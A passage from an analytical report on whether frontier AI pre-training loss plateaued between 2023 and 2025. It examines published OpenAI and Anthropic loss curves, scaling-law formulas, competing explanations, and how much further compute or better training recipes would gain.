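| Marin's 535B mixture-of-experts model | Four smaller runs | To the first 14.6% of the large run | Marin's official scaling law | Average error of 0.058 nats |
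| Models of 430M to 1.2B | Models of up to 430M | Up to 10× compute | Language-model predictor | Average errors of 0.017 and 0.022 nats |

### Why the successes may not be typical

The accurate forecasts took a lot of preparation. OpenAI could not tune GPT-4 extensively at full size, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably across scales. Delphi's recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is about a fifth at 600 billion tokens. Delphi's optimizer also keeps the size of most weight matrices constant, which removes the need to retune weight decay. Delphi's hyperparameter sweep alone took 3,737 runs.

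Small differences in a training recipe can overwhelm the effect of scale. Choshen and colleagues point out that Pythia's developers trained its 6.9-billion-parameter model before and after fixing inconsistencies in their code, and the two versions differ in loss by 40 percent. A scaling law based only on parameter count and amount of training data could not have predicted this difference.

Comparing whole loss curves is one way to check that recipes match. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* rescales each curve so that compute and loss both equal 1 at the end of training. With learning-rate decay, the rescaled curves of well-tuned models of different sizes agree more closely than the curves of one model trained with different random seeds. When the hyperparameters scale badly, the curves stop matching. A lab could run this check on its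 small models before using their losses in a forecast.

Successful forecasts are also more likely to be published. OpenAI released its GPT-4 forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts it made or how accurate they were. Most academic tests are retrospective: the researchers already had the large model's loss when they chose a formula and decided which runs to include. Such tests can still produce poor predictions. Zhao and Ren's were off by 6 to 10 percent for the largest Pythia models, even though their formula included a floor. The forecasts Marin announced in advance are the best protection against this bias, but there are only a few, all from one team.

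### What a 1 percent error means at different scales

Percentage errors in loss make forecasts seem more precise than they are, because the floor makes up most of the loss at large scale. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla formula is correct and a compute-optimal run finishes with a loss 1 percent above its forecast. The last column shows how much compute an on-trend run would have needed to reach that loss.

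| Compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | 1% error in nats | Share of excess loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 0.026 | 3% | 83% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.021 | 7% | 70% |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.020 | 14% | 49% |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.019 | 30% | 23% |

At 10^26 FLOP, a 1 percent shortfall would mean the lab could have reached the same loss with less than a quarter of the compute. That would be a serious plateau, yet it is well within the 4 percent error that Choshen and colleagues considered good. Even an error as small as Delphi's 0.2 percent would equal a loss of 28 percent of the compute at that scale. As models approach the floor, detecting the same loss of efficiency requires more accurate forecasts.

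## Did pre-training at the leading labs plateau between 2023 and 2025?

Pre-training loss barely fell across OpenAI's released models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The loss of Anthropic's models kept falling over those years, apart from a pause of about eight months. Neither company has published how much compute it used to train each model, so the trend in released models doesn't show whether larger training runs had stopped reducing loss.

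### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a muted reception.

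These reports relied largely on what insiders thought of the models' abilities. Outsiders had no series of losses to check the reports against until November 2026.

### OpenAI's losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models on a fixed set of held-out code. Most of the exact values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

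| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight segments to these losses by release date, leaving out the internal model. The segments meet in February 2026, and their slopes are the rates of 0.022 and 0.156 a year, which makes the second about seven times as steep as the first. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

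Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rate of 0.022 a year overstates the improvement in the middle years. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01 in two years. On his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and points out that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

The flat stretch probably contains fewer pre-training runs than models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, and o3 is within 0.002 of them, as one would expect if OpenAI made all three from the same base model or close variants of it. Some outside observers suspect that OpenAI also built GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's base, with newer text added. If so, much of the apparent plateau is one pre-training run that OpenAI used again and again, while it improved its products through later stages of training. (GPT-4o and o3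 score 127 and 149 on one capability index, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes.)

A lab's latest release also doesn't always have the lowest loss the lab can achieve, because the lab may prefer a base model that has a higher loss but takes less compute to run. OpenAI released o3 two months after GPT-4.5, and o3's loss was 0.026 higher.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now the company's chief science officer, presented it as a reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant. 机器之心 lists these values:

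| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
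| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

The curve is clearly flat only from June 2024 to February 2025, a period that includes the months of the slowdown reports. All three models in that stretch belong to Anthropic's middle tier, Sonnet, and their equal losses suggest that they share a base model too. The loss had fallen by about another 0.012 by mid-2025, so Anthropic's pause was much shorter than OpenAI's.

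Anthropic's loss may also have fallen faster in 2026, but this is less certain. It fell by an average of 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. From April to November 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year if the November internal model is the endpoint, but released models account for only about half of that fall. METR also judges the acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, as Techkoll reports.

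Including internal models steepens the end of the curve because the graph shows released models at their release dates but internal models at a date before any release. Anthropic's August internal model, for example, had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which came out later. If the graph showed the November model at its eventual release date, the fall in loss since April would be spread over more months, and the rate would be lower than 0.043 a year.

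The levels of the two companies' curves can't be compared, because each company used its own test text and tokenizer. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 3.2 times that of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word, but it would need to produce 3.2 times as many to explain the whole gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, probably the choice of text. The research models that Luo and colleagues trained on computer code had losses of about 0.26 on their own test set. That is lower than Claude 3 Opus's loss on Anthropic's test set, but it doesn't show that they were better models.

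### Why a curve by release date is not a scaling law

A scaling law assumes a constant recipe, but between two releases a lab may change the model's size, the amount and kind of text, the architecture and the training settings all at once. One can represent these changes roughly by writing

excess loss = k(hC)^(−κ)

where C is training compute, k and κ are constants, and h is the efficiency of the recipe. If h is 2, the run reaches the loss that an older reference recipe would reach with twice the compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

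rate of fall of ln(excess loss) = κ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of h)

where both growth rates are logarithmic. A plateau in the scaling law means that κ has become small. A flat stretch on a graph by date can also occur when κ is unchanged but neither compute nor efficiency is growing much.

For example, if two labs follow the refitted Chinchilla law, with a κ of 0.178, each might have a model at 10^24 FLOP whose excess loss is 0.14 nats. If the product hC grows 1.3-fold in a year at the first lab, its loss falls by 0.0065 nats. If hC grows sixfold at the second lab, its loss falls by 0.039 nats. The second lab's loss falls six times as fast, which is within METR's range for OpenAI's acceleration, even though both labs follow the same scaling law.

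Efficiency can change a lot even when compute does not. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, better data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year on average. The frontier labs' gains may have been quite different, since these experiments used public methods and very little compute.

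Patel and Han measured progress on ten relatively easy benchmarks, which were noisier than loss on one fixed text, because their models had different training data. Differences in training data are also a problem for OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, where a new data mix can lower the loss simply by being more like the test text.

Compute was probably not the main reason for Anthropic's progress in 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A graph of loss against compute for these models would therefore mix several training recipes, and a line fitted to the points would overstate what compute alone achieves.

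### How much did the larger GPT-4.5 gain?

GPT-4.5 is the closest test of scale in the data because it was larger than the models released around the same time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, so the larger model predicted OpenAI's code better. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, but the later results allow a rough estimate of how much compute that improvement corresponds to.

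The internal model reached a loss of 0.732 on the same test set. If the tokenizer and context length did not change, the floor is at most 0.732, so GPT-4o's excess loss was at least 0.172. With an exponent of 0.178, ten times as much compute would remove 34 percent of the excess, or at least 0.058. The actual improvement of 0.028 corresponds to at most about 2.7 times as much compute with an unchanged recipe.

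If GPT-4.5 used around ten times GPT-4o's compute, it gained at most about half of what this calculation predicts, which would fit the disappointment described in the 2024 reports. If it used three times GPT-4o's compute, its gain was close to the trend.

The calculation also assumes that the exponent from web text applies to OpenAI's code. This is reasonable, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that excess losses on different data sets fall at similar rates. The calculation assumes, less safely, that the old and new recipes had the same floor. A model trained on relatively little code levels off at a higher loss on code, so GPT-4o's recipe might have had a floor well above 0.732. In that case scale could have removed less of its loss, and GPT-4.5 did better than the calculation suggests.

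### A backlog of improvements

One explanation for OpenAI's curve is that the company did little to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied its accumulated improvements all at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit.

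The timing is plausible. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time to fix earlier problems and then scale up in one or more overlapping steps, using compute that had since become available. gw treats OpenAI's earlier failure to scale as common knowledge but gives no loss or compute figures for the failed attempts. gw also does not claim that the explanation is certain.

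*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in proposals to cap loss as a safety measure. If a company keeps finding better methods but can't use them in large runs, the unused progress builds up and allows very fast growth once the obstacle is gone. OpenAI's obstacle would have been technical trouble rather than a rule.

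Anthropic's curve gives this reading some support. Anthropic's loss fell by 15 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same period, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's fell by 16 percent, nearly all of it in 2026. Similar declines are what one would expect if OpenAI had been catching up, but the match could be a coincidence, because the test sets differ and the loss floors are unknown. Anthropic's loss was also falling again by mid-2025, which is evidence against the idea that pre-training had stopped working everywhere.

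### Faster research

Another possibility is that researchers began to find improvements more quickly, perhaps with help from AI. The low compute of the 2026 Claude models fits this, since better methods must explain much of their progress. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects another burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

However, the backlog explanation also predicts better methods. The two explanations differ over when researchers found those methods, and a loss curve shows only when a lab released a model that used them. If all of AI research had sped up, one might have expected a matching break in broad indices of capability. METR found none in two such indices, though both also reflect progress after pre-training. Both explanations could also be partly right, with a backlog causing the abrupt start and faster research sustaining the fall.

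### A fault in the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measured loss on code, and newer models train on more code, so their loss there could fall faster than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but considers it possible, and points out that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out data.

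Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a partial test. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concludes that the use of code matters little.

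This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. These differences in size alone would produce a strong correlation, even if newer models had gained a few extra percent on code. A more direct test would compare models of similar size but different ages.

The test set's small size is probably a lesser problem than its source. Every model predicts the same passages, so an unusually difficult passage raises all of their losses and has little effect on the differences between models. But adding more text from the same codebase would not show whether progress on that codebase is typical of progress elsewhere.

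Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 under the old one. Its improvement on GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and part of the plateau would disappear. The switch can't explain why the loss stayed flat after GPT-4o, or why it fell in 2026. A second switch would have had to increase the number of tokens by 19 percent to produce the entire fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

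Changes in training can distort the measurement too. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists ways to raise a base model's measured loss without weakening the finished product, such as changing the final decay of the learning rate or training for something other than next-token prediction. He describes them as ways to evade a cap, but a lab could make the same changes for ordinary reasons and produce a misleading bend in its loss curve.

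### What would decide between the explanations

The most useful addition would be the plot against training compute that Raschka asked for, because it would show whether any plateau came from extra compute helping less than scaling laws predict or from labs not adding compute.

| Explanation | Expected pattern against compute | Another way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling stopped paying off | Models from 2023 to 2025 took far more compute for nearly the same loss | Train several sizes with the 2024 recipe and look for the same flattening |
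| OpenAI did not scale up, then used a backlog | Most models from the slow years took similar compute, and the 2026 models lie on or below the old trend | See whether the fall slows once the backlog runs out |
| Research sped up | Each new model in 2026 lies further below the old trend | Date the improvements from internal experiments |
| The test set distorts progress | The odd shape may remain on the new axis | Measure the same models on other text, in bits per byte |

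Compute figures would need to come with a list of which models share a base. If a lab counts the pre-training of GPT-4o's base once for each product that uses it, one run could look like several failed attempts to improve. The figures should also include unreleased runs, because a lab may never release a disappointing large model, and a plot of released models alone would then make scaling look more reliable than it was.

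OpenAI could separate the effect of compute from that of the recipe by training small models with its 2023, 2025 and 2026 recipes at the same few compute budgets, much as Patel and Han did with public recipes. If the 2026 recipe gave a much lower loss at every budget, better methods would explain a large part of the recent fall in loss. If the recipes gave similar losses, the fall would have to come mainly from scale, or from gains that appear only in large models.

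## What does a plateau imply for the returns to further scale?

The returns to further scale after a plateau in pre-training loss depend on what caused the plateau. If the models are close to the irreducible loss, even a hundredfold increase in compute will barely lower their loss. But a much smaller change can lower it a lot if the plateau comes from too little data or poor training settings. A forecast therefore needs to identify the cause as well as fit the curve, and it applies only to the training recipe that produced the curve.

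### What more compute buys when nothing is wrong

Along the compute-optimal path, the excess loss is proportional to C^(−κ), where κ is 0.155 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.178 in the refit. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the excess loss by about 0.49 under the original fit and 0.44 under the refit.

According to Zhao and Ren, the same law implies that halving the excess takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. This multiplier is about 88 under the original fit and 49 under the refit. The 49-fold increase comes from using 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much data.

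Each hundredfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining excess loss, so the gain in nats gets smaller. Under the refit, going from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.18 nats, continuing to 10^26 lowers it by another 0.08, and continuing to 10^28 lowers it by another 0.04. Because the fit already predicts this slowdown, a lab can call its results a plateau only if its gains are smaller than predicted.

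### Converting a shortfall into compute

Suppose that a run's forecast excess loss is ε and that the run finishes m nats above the forecast. A run on the trend would have reached the same disappointing loss with less compute. If it used C/F instead of C, its excess would be εF^κ. Setting this equal to ε + m gives

F = (1 + m/ε)^(1/κ)

so the shortfall is equivalent to losing all but 1/F of the compute. The table applies the formula to a shortfall of 0.01 nats.

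| Compute (FLOP) | Forecast excess, refit | F, refit | F, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 10^22 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 2.29 | 1.84 |

A shortfall of 0.01 nats matters more at larger scale because doubling compute reduces the loss by less. Under the refit, the reduction is 0.038 nats at 10^22 FLOP but only 0.007 at 10^26.

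At large scale, F is smaller under the original fit because that fit has a lower floor, so the same miss is a smaller fraction of the excess loss. Anyone who states a shortfall as a multiple of compute should therefore also state the assumed floor.

The formula also applies to a flat stretch. Under the refit, raising compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP should lower the loss by 0.072 nats. If the loss falls by 0.030 nats instead, the larger run is 0.042 nats above the forecast and F is 4.3. The tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by as much as a 2.3-fold increase should under the refit.

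### One shortfall, several forecasts

Predicting the next run's loss requires knowing the cause of a shortfall as well as its size. In the example just given, the run at 10^24 FLOP finished with a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.96, and the next run will use 10^25 FLOP.

| What happens at the next scale | Forecast loss at 10^25 FLOP | Fall from 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab finds the fault and corrects it | 1.91 | 0.09 |
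| The fault wastes the same share of compute again | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| The fault adds the same 0.042 nats again | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| The slow stretch continues at the same rate | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The improvement in the most favourable case is about three times as large as in the least favourable one. All four cases assume the same exponent and floor, so a better estimate of either would not show which case applies, but an experiment that tests the cause of the plateau could.

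### From cause to forecast

When a plateau comes from a floor or a shortage, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives the returns to further scale. The table shows how far the loss should fall from three starting points.

| Starting point | Loss | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100B parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100B parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
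| 1B parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 2.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The last two models have the same loss but need opposite remedies. A lab that knew only the loss and tried the wrong remedy would use ten times the compute to reduce the loss by 0.04 nats, and might well conclude that scaling had stopped working.

Changing parameters and data together shows whether a plateau comes from a nearby floor or from a shortage of either one. A lab can divide both by ten, which takes a hundredth of the original compute, rather than multiply both by ten, which takes a hundred times the original. Dividing both should raise the loss by 0.18 nats from the first starting point, 0.56 from the one with too little data and 0.53 from the one with too few parameters.

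The next table extends this to all five situations that people call a plateau.

| Kind of plateau | More parameters | More data | More compute, well divided | Experiment to confirm the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to a floor | Very little | Very little | A hundredfold increase removes about half of a small excess | Divide parameters and data by ten together; the loss should rise only modestly |
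| Shortage of data (for a shortage of parameters, swap the two resources) | Almost nothing | A large fall | A large fall, if most of it goes to data | Train the flat sizes on a quarter of the unique text; the loss should rise sharply |
| Fault of counting or training | Unclear until the lab corrects the fault | Unclear until then | The ordinary trend after correction | Retune a flat size and its neighbours with equal effort |
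| Stall followed by a renewed fall | Little within the stall, then ordinary or faster gains | A large fall if new text replaces harmful repeats | Little until the models are past the stall | Train two sizes beyond the flat stretch |
| Run of released models that barely improve | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast | Train small models with one recipe at several compute budgets |

Correcting a training fault can lower the loss more than a larger run would. Under the refit, if poor settings add 0.05 nats to the loss of a run at 10^24 FLOP, a well-tuned run would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute.

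After a temporary stall, the forecast depends on whether larger models return to the original trend. Suppose that losses follow Kaplan's line, stay flat over a fourfold increase in parameters, then fall at the old slope again. Losses after the stall remain about 11 percent above the old line, so reaching any given loss takes four times as many parameters as the line predicts. Each further doubling of parameters still reduces loss by the same percentage as before the stall. If the larger models instead return to the old line, as some did in the repeated-text experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, loss falls faster than usual just after the stall.

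### A forecasting procedure

The following order puts the checks that could remove the plateau before the ones that try to explain it.

1. Repeat the flat sizes with new random seeds. At 10^22 FLOP, if the seed changes the loss with a standard deviation of 1 percent, it takes about 18 runs to measure a shortfall of 0.01 nats to within two standard errors, ignoring any error in the forecast. If the standard deviation is 0.2 percent, one run is enough.

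2. Add sizes between the flat ones and beyond them. A new size in the middle shows whether one odd model created the plateau, and at least two larger sizes are needed to see a recovery.

3. Plot the residuals in order of size and look for a pattern. This is a weak test with few models. If four of eight residuals are positive and four negative, a random order would group them into three or fewer blocks of the same sign about 11 percent of the time. A neat curve through eight residuals is thus a reason to train more models, but hardly proof of a bend.

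4. Fit several forms, with and without a floor and with and without a break. A straight line on log-log axes has two constants, a power law with a floor has three, and the broken law of Caballero and colleagues has six with one break and nine with two. A family of five sizes can't test either broken law.

5. Hold out the largest models and compare how well each form predicts them. The gap between the fitted and held-out models should be as close as possible to the gap between the largest model and the target. A form that predicts well at three times the fitted compute has passed an easy test if the planned run is a hundred times larger.

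6. Report the spread between forms as well as the error within each one. In the earlier example with three model sizes, the straight-line forecasts agreed closely with one another but were all too low.

At large scale, the choice of floor usually matters more than the error in the exponent. Zhao and Ren point out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. If κ is off by 0.01, extrapolating from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP changes the forecast excess by about 10 percent, which is 0.006 nats under the refit. By comparison, the floors of the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.12 nats.

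If the forms still give different predictions after all six steps, the lab can choose its next run to distinguish between them. The most useful size is one where the predictions differ by several times the seed variation, even if the lab eventually wants to build a different size.

### A new recipe needs a new curve

A scaling curve can't predict what a better training recipe would achieve. Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways new methods can change the curve. Some reduce the compute needed for a given result by the same factor at every scale, which shifts the curve sideways. Others change its slope, so their advantage grows with compute.

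The transformer, for example, changed the slope of the scaling curve. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older recurrent design, to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A plateau in the LSTM's curve would have been no evidence of how far transformers could go. The transformer's advantage at today's scales is much less certain. Extending the measured lines to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17.

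Changes of this kind have been large even without a new architecture. In September 2026, Patel and Han measured a 12.0-fold gain from six years of better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes, which is about 44-fold in total if the gains multiply. Under the refitted law, 44 times the compute would roughly halve the excess loss. This suggests how much a forecast made with a 2019 recipe could have missed by 2025, though the conversion is rough.

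Patel and Han measured these gains in benchmark scores, not loss. The data and model improvements were mostly independent. The sum of their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so a lab could probably benefit from either without the other.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26, and the balance between gains from data and gains from model research may change at larger scales. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it. They also argue that compute savings understate the value of model research, much of which went into making very large runs stable and practical. Small runs benefit little from that work, but without it a lab's largest models might train badly, and the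 lab might mistake the result for a plateau.

In a more recent example, the AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open base model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. On a single curve with the refitted exponent, this reduction in compute would have doubled the excess loss. Magic then increased its compute tenfold and reached a lower perplexity than any publicly available open base model.

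Nobody has a comparably good way to forecast the next recipe. Epoch AI found that error bars on published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its newsletter's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, for all training, including the stages after pre-training. Even a twofold gain would outweigh a 0.01-nat shortfall at 10^24 FLOP, which is equivalent to a 1.5-fold difference in compute. A real plateau in a lab's current recipe is therefore a good reason not to scale that recipe further, but a much weaker reason to expect the lab's next models to be no better.

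### Flat loss and rising capability

Loss also only partly measures what a finished model can do. Kaplan describes it as useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but later reinforcement learning can add a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

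| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which suggests that its extra pre-training improved the product, though OpenAI may also have changed the later training stages.

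Epoch AI finds the same pattern more broadly in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year.

Ivanov estimated how much of this progress happens without any fall in loss. He modeled the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models as a linear function of the base model's loss and the finished model's release date, which accounted for 90 percent of the variance. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

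If that relation held during a complete plateau in loss, capability would keep rising at about half its recent speed. This estimate may be too high, because the data come from a period when base models were also improving, and reinforcement learning might achieve less on a base model that has stopped improving. It may also be too low, because a lab facing a plateau would move people and compute into the later stages of training, which could speed them up. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed labs, especially if they could improve their models only after pre-training.

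A faster fall in loss does not necessarily show up in capability scores either. The two indices have no break that matches OpenAI's 2026 acceleration. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from a METR research note of 5 December 2026 that may explain this. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and the indices let them use many. Earlier progress in that skill could have raised scores while loss was flat, and slower progress could now be hiding part of the benefit of lower loss.

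Loss predicts performance even less reliably on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a smooth, predictable function of loss on only 18 of them. On the others it was noisy, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

The text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. One comparison tested models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on the question-answering task CoQA. The RedPajama models reached good performance sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on computer code. Loss could therefore plateau on one test text while performance improves steadily on a task that depends on different knowledge.

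The usual reply is that loss is a good guide to task performance when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *LLMs on the Line*. Lourie, Hu and Cho likewise cite several studies in which models with the same loss performed about equally well on tasks, even though they differed in size and in the number of tokens they were trained on. The reversal between C4 and RedPajama fits this view, because the models had different training data.

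The reply is persuasive for plateaus measured in scaling studies, where every model is trained on the same data mix and gets no later training. If loss is flat across several model sizes, the base models' average performance on tasks is probably nearly flat too. The reply doesn't apply to GPT-4o and o3, which may share a base model and differ mainly in their later training. To find out whether a plateau will limit its products, a lab can train the smallest and largest models on the plateau with the same reinforcement learning and compare the results.
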